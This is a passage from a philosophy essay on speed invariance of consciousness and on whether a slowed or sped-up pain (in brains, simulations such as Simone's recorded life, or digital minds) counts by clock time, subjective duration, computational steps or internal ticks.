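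The best-known objections of this kind do not depend on slowness either. Ned Block imagines the population of China calling one another by telephone in the pattern of a brain's activity. In *The China Brain*, he says of such a system that there is "prima facie doubt whether it has any mental states at all". He is worried about what it is made of and how it works. Mogensen raises the same doubt about beer cans and string without mentioning speed. Vasco says he cannot see how any set of simple logical operations could be conscious, which would apply equally to the fastest computer.

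Maudlin gives such reactions no weight because he finds it just as mysterious that neurons produce toothaches. He argues separately that computational theories of consciousness contradict themselves. In outline, these theories imply that running the right program is enough for an experience and that some computation is necessary for it. He argues that these claims cannot both be true if experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time. None of these claims involves a minimum speed. If his argument succeeds, it refutes the computational defence of speed invariance, but not the view that experience depends on physical events and the ratios of their durations.

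Someone who holds that view can treat the clerk's writing on paper like the cards that listed a machine's states. They can say that the writing need not produce any experience, because it is not a slow run of a brain.

This reply does not settle another of Suber's cases, in which a brain's electricity and chemistry are slowed but everything else about it stays the same. If every process in a living brain and its surroundings took 10¹⁶ times as long, a second of toothache would again last 317 million years, and ink or beer cans could not explain the strangeness. Anyone who thinks the toothache has gone would have to say how long a throb of pain can take and still hurt.

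## Does the same experience, run more slowly, contain more pleasure or pain?

Suppose that a toothache stretched over 317 million years still hurts, but lasts only a second for the sufferer. If a pain's badness depends on clock time, the clerk who works through the program by hand is doing something terrible. If it depends on how long the pain lasts for the sufferer, the clerk is causing one second of toothache. People who agree that the slow pain feels exactly like a fast one can still disagree about which duration determines how bad it is.

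### Simone's recorded life

Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone. Tiny probes, scattered through her nervous system at birth, record its activity down to the molecular level for the rest of her life. After her death, people use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her life, which they run several times at different clock speeds. Each run creates a new person who has the same experiences as Simone. Some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades. If Simone lived for 80 years, a one-hour run goes about 700,000 times as fast as she did and simulates a twenty-minute headache in less than two milliseconds.

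Many people draw a conclusion about value from cases like this:

1. Simone and her copies have the same experiences, which feel the same from the inside.
2. So, as far as their experiences are concerned, all these lives are equally good for the people who live them.
3. The same pains and pleasures take very different amounts of clock time in different runs.
4. So clock time does not determine how much a pain or pleasure counts.
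5. Subjective duration is the same in every run, so it is probably what counts.

Mogensen grants that if the lives are equally good, subjective duration is the best explanation. But he sees no good reason to believe that they are equally good. He considers two arguments that they are. The first is that the copies cannot tell their experiences apart, and the second is that the computer carries out the same computation each time. He rejects the second because it relies on a model that leaves out time.

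The conclusion is most tempting when the mind is run fast. *The Subject in Subjective Time* asks readers to imagine having a headset removed in an arcade and remembering that their whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. If feelings were measured by clock time, all the joy and suffering of those decades would count for no more than a few minutes of ordinary feeling. The essay rejects this. A player given false memories of a long life would react the same way on waking, so the reaction alone proves little. But the player of the fast game really did have all those experiences.

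### Measuring pain by the sufferer's own time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that subjective duration is what counts, and they call this the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. They offer it without argument, as an example of the kind of principle that digital minds might need. Human ethics has not needed one because everyone's brain runs at about the same speed.

They ask whether it would be more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. If the AI runs at a thousand times human speed, then during each second of delay the human feels one second of pain and the AI feels nearly 17 minutes. By their principle, if the pains are equally intense, a doctor who can treat only one at a time should treat the AI first. An upload running at a thousandth of human speed could wait, because it would feel only 86 seconds of pain during a day's delay.

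In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest calculating subjective duration by multiplying clock time by the speed of computation. A headache that takes 20 minutes at full speed takes 40 minutes at half speed, but by this measure it lasts 20 subjective minutes either way (40 × ½ = 20), so the two runs contain the same amount of headache. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. They describe these propositions as tentative and do not defend them at length.

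Together, the two proposals have the odd consequence that a computer can double the total duration of headache by repeating each step of the program instead of pausing. Suppose a computer alternates between two copies of the program, taking one step of each in turn. Each copy runs at half speed, and after 40 minutes the computer has produced two headaches of 20 minutes each, or 40 minutes in total. If it instead runs only one copy, and pauses after each step for as long as the other copy's step would have taken, it produces one headache of 20 minutes in the same time.

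The choice of measure could matter a great deal if there were many fast minds. A mind running at a million times human speed lives through 114 subjective years in one clock hour. Mogensen notes that Shulman and Bostrom relied on subjective duration when they argued, in an earlier paper, that digital minds might one day have most of the world's well-being. If clock time is the right measure, a clock hour of a fast mind's pleasure counts no more than an hour of equally intense human pleasure.

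Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a short argument for measuring pain by subjective duration. Its main premise is that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. Its example is a five-minute pain and a ten-minute pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast. According to the post, what it is like to have these two pains is exactly the same, because that is what it means for time to seem to pass twice as fast. It follows from the premise that they are equally bad.

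To say that the fast and slow pains of the woman in the closed simulation are alike is just to assert speed invariance. The argument therefore cannot persuade anyone who doubts speed invariance, but someone who accepts speed invariance might use the argument to reach a conclusion about value. The premise about value is attractive because it is hard to see what could make a pain bad for someone except how it feels.

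The post's author still has a "lingering feeling" that the longer pain is worse, and traces it to a mistake. We can describe a ten-minute pain as ten one-minute pains in a row, which sounds like more pain than five. But more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here time seems to pass at different rates in the two cases. A better test of the premise would compare two pains that differ only in length.

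### One second and two seconds of the same pain

Mogensen describes such a pair. In the first case, a mind comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for exactly one second and then ceases to exist. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, just far enough for it to experience each brief moment as having some length, so it never thinks that the pain has gone on for a long time. In the second case, the same mind feels the same pain, but for two seconds.

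We can match each time t in the shorter pain with a time in the longer one, using the function

f(t) = 2t

so that a quarter of a second into the shorter pain corresponds to half a second into the longer one. The mind feels exactly the same at both times, and could not tell which of the two pains it was having. The same is true of every other matched pair. The function uses up every moment of both pains, with none left over. So if experiences are indistinguishable whenever some matching of this kind exists, these two are indistinguishable. But the longer pain seems worse, because it is just like the shorter one at every moment and goes on for twice as long.

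If indistinguishable pains were always equally bad, the result would be even harder to believe for longer pains. Multiplying t by 31.6 million matches one second of this pain with a year of it, and few people would say that the year was no worse.

The example defeats one argument for the claim that Simone's copies have equally good lives, but it does not show that a slow copy's pains are worse than a fast copy's. Mogensen explains in an earlier version of his paper that it also does not refute the view that subjective duration is what counts. He imagines a mind that forgets everything after a second and is in pain sometimes for one minute and sometimes for two. The mind cannot tell the difference, yet two minutes of pain are surely worse. Someone who thinks subjective duration is what counts can agree, because the subjective duration of a long pain might be the sum of the felt durations of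 its short parts. The two-minute pain has twice as many of these parts, although the mind never experiences them all together.

Lee's conclusion that five and fifteen minutes of steady pain are intrinsically alike relies on the same kind of matching, which pairs the moment t minutes into the shorter pain with the moment 3t minutes into the longer one. An ordinary person would remember how long the pain had lasted, but Lee counts that memory as part of the person's other mental states, not of the pain.

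Lee argues that a long experience has no felt length of its own. This is awkward for him, because he starts from the common-sense view that subjective duration matters. In his example, the choice is between an ordinary hour of pain and an hour of the same pain with a brain that has just doubled in speed. Most people would choose the ordinary hour, because the other seems like two hours of pain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues measure the total in an experience by adding up its intensity at each moment over clock time, which gives the same result for both hours. Lee thinks that we want to add it up over subjective time instead, but if a long experience has no felt length, there is no subjective time to add it up over.

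The nearest substitute is how long a pain seems afterwards, and Lee admits that this is a poor measure of how bad it was. You would dread an agonising operation almost as much even if a doctor promised to make it seem short afterwards. The impression can also change in the minutes after a pain, and a very intense pain may leave no impression of its length. Lee therefore suggests that our preferences about amounts of pain may have no foundation. He points out that this would be a problem for almost every theory of what makes lives go well, since these theories give some weight to how much pleasure and pain a life contains.

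Taken together, these arguments show that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- Pains that match moment for moment are exactly alike in what they are like.
- Experiences that are exactly alike in what they are like are equally good or bad.
- A steady pain is worse if it lasts longer.

Someone who rejects the claim about matching moments has to claim that the pain as a whole has a felt length, such as the inner measure that Lee argues against. Someone who rejects the claim about equal value can say that a pain is worse when it lasts longer by the clock, even though nobody feels the extra time. Someone who denies that longer steady pains are worse has to accept that a year of agony might be no worse than a second of it.

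### The slowed game of Asteroids

Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, describes a similar conflict using an evening spent playing the arcade game Asteroids. Pruss writes that if the game and the player's brain both slowed down, the player would get the same total pleasure over a longer time. But if one person has a steady, moderate pleasure for five minutes and another has the same pleasure for ten, the second obviously gets about twice as much. One way to give the second person those ten minutes is to take a five-minute pleasure and run their whole life at half speed. It then seems that the second person should get twice as much pleasure as the first, but also that they should get the same amount.

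Pruss once hoped to solve the paradox by supposing that time comes in tiny indivisible moments, but now thinks this makes it worse. If each moment of physical time contains some pleasure, the slowed game contains twice as many pleasurable moments. A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* accepts this consequence. The commenter imagines a mind with only two states, 0 for unconscious and 1 for conscious, and gives each conscious moment a value of 1. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is worth 2. At half speed, each state lasts two moments, so the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and is worth 4. This view assumes that time has smallest units and still measures an experience's value by clock time.

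### Counting steps

A defender of speed invariance can answer that slowing a pleasure or pain does not add more of it. If the simulated woman's headache lasts longer at the same speed, her program runs more steps, whereas slowing the program makes the headache last longer without adding any steps.

| Headache | Clock time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes at full speed | 20 minutes | 12 million |
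| 40 minutes at full speed | 40 minutes | 24 million |
| 20 minutes by her own clock, at half speed | 40 minutes | 12 million |
| 20 minutes at full speed, run twice | 40 minutes | 24 million |

This also lets the defender answer Mogensen's example. If a computer produced his two pains at the same speed, the one-second pain would take 10,000 steps and the two-second pain 20,000, so their steps could not be paired one to one. The function f(t) = 2t works only because it matches instants of clock time, and both pains contain infinitely many instants. The defender can therefore adopt a narrower principle, that pains are equally bad if they match step for step. Under this principle, the slowed headache is no worse than the fast one, and the steady two-second pain can still be worse than the one-second pain.

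The number of steps cannot be quite the right measure, though, because programmers choose how much brain activity each step covers. If they halve the amount, the same headache takes twice as many steps, and nobody would expect it to become twice as bad. Simulated time avoids this problem. Let p be the intensity of the pain, t the time on a clock outside and s the time on the clocks inside. At a constant speed r, the inside clocks advance by r for each unit of outside time, so ds = r dt. Adding up the pain over clock time gives

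∫ p dt = (1/r) ∫ p ds

which doubles when the speed halves. If we multiply the intensity by the speed first, we get

∫ p r dt = ∫ p ds

and the speed disappears from the result. This is Bostrom and Shulman's measure with intensity included. *The Subject in Subjective Time* arrives at a similar formula, ∫E(t)T′(t)dt, where E(t) is the value of the experience at clock time t and T′(t) is how fast the subject's thinking advances.

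The essay defends the formula by comparing experience with physical processes in the brain. If a brain uses up a certain quantity of a hormone, then at half speed it takes twice as long to use up the same quantity. If we took a snapshot every second and added up the hormone in use in each, the total would double, because each molecule would appear in twice as many snapshots. The author suspects that adding up pain over clock time involves the same error. But pain might be more like the light from a lamp, which gives out twice as much if it stays on for twice as long. The comparison doesn't show which model is better.

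Mogensen raised a different worry about this proposal in discussion with the author. The formula measures how much of the subject each feeling happens to, and it takes the subject to be a stream of thought. We might just as well identify ourselves with our feelings, in which case the speed of thought would have no obvious relevance. The author also concedes that unchanging mental states may be a counterexample. If nothing in a mind's thinking advances during a steady pain, T′(t) is zero and the formula gives the pain no weight, however long it lasts.

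Measuring pain by steps or simulated time has a similar difficulty with pauses. When the small machine described earlier stayed at step 4 for an hour with its pain flag on, it took no more steps than in its fast run. If a conscious program paused like this in the middle of a throb of pain, the pause would add no pain to the total by either measure. Someone who thinks the pain continues during the pause will find that hard to accept.

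It is also unclear how to compare different kinds of mind. Simulated time can be used to compare two runs of the woman's program because the same events happen in both. A digital mind that is not a copy of any brain might have no clock or heartbeat like hers, and then nothing would determine how much of its processing equals one of her minutes.

### Pains that happen at ticks

Pruss's own solution is to count the ticks of a kind of internal clock. Suppose the brain contains such a clock and produces pleasure only when it ticks. If the clock ticks ten times a second, five minutes of Asteroids contains 3,000 ticks and ten minutes contains 6,000. If everything runs at half speed, ten minutes contains only 3,000, so the slowed player gets the same pleasure as someone who plays for five minutes at full speed.

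A tick takes time. If there is pleasure at every instant of a tick, then a tick that lasts twice as long seems to contain twice as much pleasure, and the paradox returns. Pruss therefore denies that anyone feels pleasure or pain at an instant. In a computer, a tick can be a change from high voltage to low, which is never quite instantaneous. In Pruss's model, a pain consists of such a change together with a further brain state that is not painful by itself. We count the changes and ignore how long each one takes.

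This also deals with Mogensen's example. If there is no pain at an instant, there are no painful instants for f(t) = 2t to match, and the longer pain is worse because it contains more ticks. But this implies that someone with a toothache is not in pain at this instant, which is odd. Pruss notes that this will trouble presentists, who believe that only the present exists.

Pruss (2025) raises a related difficulty in a later post, *Consciousness and the open future*, which suggests that human pains have a minimum length. Suppose the minimum is a tenth of a second, and a laser destroys someone's head three quarters of that time after a pain seems to begin. The person never felt the pain, so whether someone is in pain halfway through that tenth of a second depends on what happens afterwards. If the minimum stretched with the rest of the simulation, it would be 100 seconds at a thousandth of full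 speed. Whether the woman was in pain 50 seconds after a pain seemed to begin would then depend on whether the technicians switched the computer off during the next 50 seconds.

Mogensen has a more general objection to measuring pain by counting separate experiences. Human consciousness may come in frames, but consciousness does not seem to require this, so a mind's experience could flow without any breaks. If such a mind has no separate experiences during a minute of pain, its pain counts for nothing. If it has infinitely many, a second of its pain seems to count for more than a lifetime of ours. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness is a single experience, then eight hours of pain is no worse for this mind than one second, provided that it is unconscious before and after.

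A defender could say that the objection does not apply to the woman, since her program runs in steps. The steps would make it possible to count her experiences, but would not explain why the number matters. If dividing a minute of pain into more pieces does not make it worse for a continuous mind, it is unclear why it should make it worse for her.

One explanation Mogensen considers is that finer frames might let someone feel brief peaks of pain that coarser ones would average out. Some philosophers think a pain's badness increases faster than its intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, a pain that switched between 8 and 2 would have an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 would have a badness of 25. But this makes no difference to a pain that is already steady.

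The other explanation is that frames are short bursts of pain separated by unconscious gaps. If the bursts come more often without getting shorter, they fill more of the clock. If each burst normally lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing all the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

With bursts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 70 milliseconds, the limit is about 3.3. A mind running a million times faster than a human could therefore suffer a million times as much per hour only if humans were conscious for less than a millionth of their waking lives. Mogensen points out that, on this explanation, clock time is what matters, as long as we leave out the gaps.

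### Do idle waits count?

If unconscious gaps do not count, running a mind on a slower computer may not add any pain, even when we measure pain in real-world time. Lowering the processor's clock speed only lengthens the idle wait between ticks. In a comment on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader argued that the length of this wait matters no more than the length of a dreamless sleep.

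Suppose that at full speed the circuits are active all the time. At a thousandth of that speed, the woman's 20-minute headache takes nearly two weeks, but the circuits are active for only 20 minutes of that time. If she feels pain only while they are active, she has 20 minutes of pain in both runs. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that someone who believes in unconscious gaps might deny that Simone's experiences take different amounts of clock time in different runs. In that case, the lives could be equally good even if clock time is the right measure.

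The reply depends on her being unconscious during the waits, and she might not be. Mogensen compares human consciousness to a liquid crystal screen, which keeps showing one picture until the next replaces it. The woman's circuits hold their voltages during the waits, so her experience might likewise continue until the next tick changes it.

Even if the waits are unconscious, the reply covers only one way of slowing a mind. If every physical process in the computer slowed down together, the circuits would be active for longer as well. And if we count only active time, replacing a chip with one whose signals settle twice as fast would halve the woman's pain, though she would notice no difference. The reply also does not make Simone's copies equal to Simone, because neurons work much more slowly than transistors.

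Another reader asked what would happen if the bursts of experience had no length. Their total length would be zero, however many there were and however painful, so we would have to count them instead. A slow run and a fast run would contain the same number. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he needed to think about further. The reader thought there might be no fact about how to weigh a mind made of such instants against a continuous one.

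### What Mogensen concludes

Mogensen's main thesis is that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one is not worse merely because it feels longer. On one theory, for example, time feels slow when thoughts speed up, and he sees no reason why faster thoughts should in themselves make a pain worse. *The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that this example makes us imagine an ordinary racing mind. If our perceptual processes sped up too, the world would seem to move in slow motion, and it would be less obvious that the change was unimportant.

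Simone's copies present the opposite case, since their experiences feel the same but take different amounts of clock time. Clock time might not matter in this case, even if felt duration does not matter when clock time is fixed. Mogensen rejects the arguments that Simone and her copies have equally good lives, but he does not argue that a slow copy suffers more than a fast one.

Mogensen also answers an argument from Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for the research group Rethink Priorities. Schukraft reasons that how bad an electric shock is depends on how intense the pain feels, not on how strong the current is, so it should also depend on how long the pain seems to last. Mogensen replies that the strength of the current corresponds to how long the current flows, and the intensity of the pain corresponds to how long the pain lasts. If you touch a hot stove for a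 moment and your hand hurts for an hour, the hour is what matters, and an ordinary clock can measure it.

He concludes that people who believe in subjective duration now have to explain what it is and why it matters, and he admits he cannot rule out that some theory he has not considered does this. In the earlier version of his paper, he says he has no positive argument for measuring pain by clock time, though he finds the idea more plausible than it first appears. He also takes seriously the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that longer pains may be worse for a reason that has nothing essentially to do with time or how it feels. Pruss's count of ticks would be one example, since it ignores how long each tick takes and how long it seems to take.
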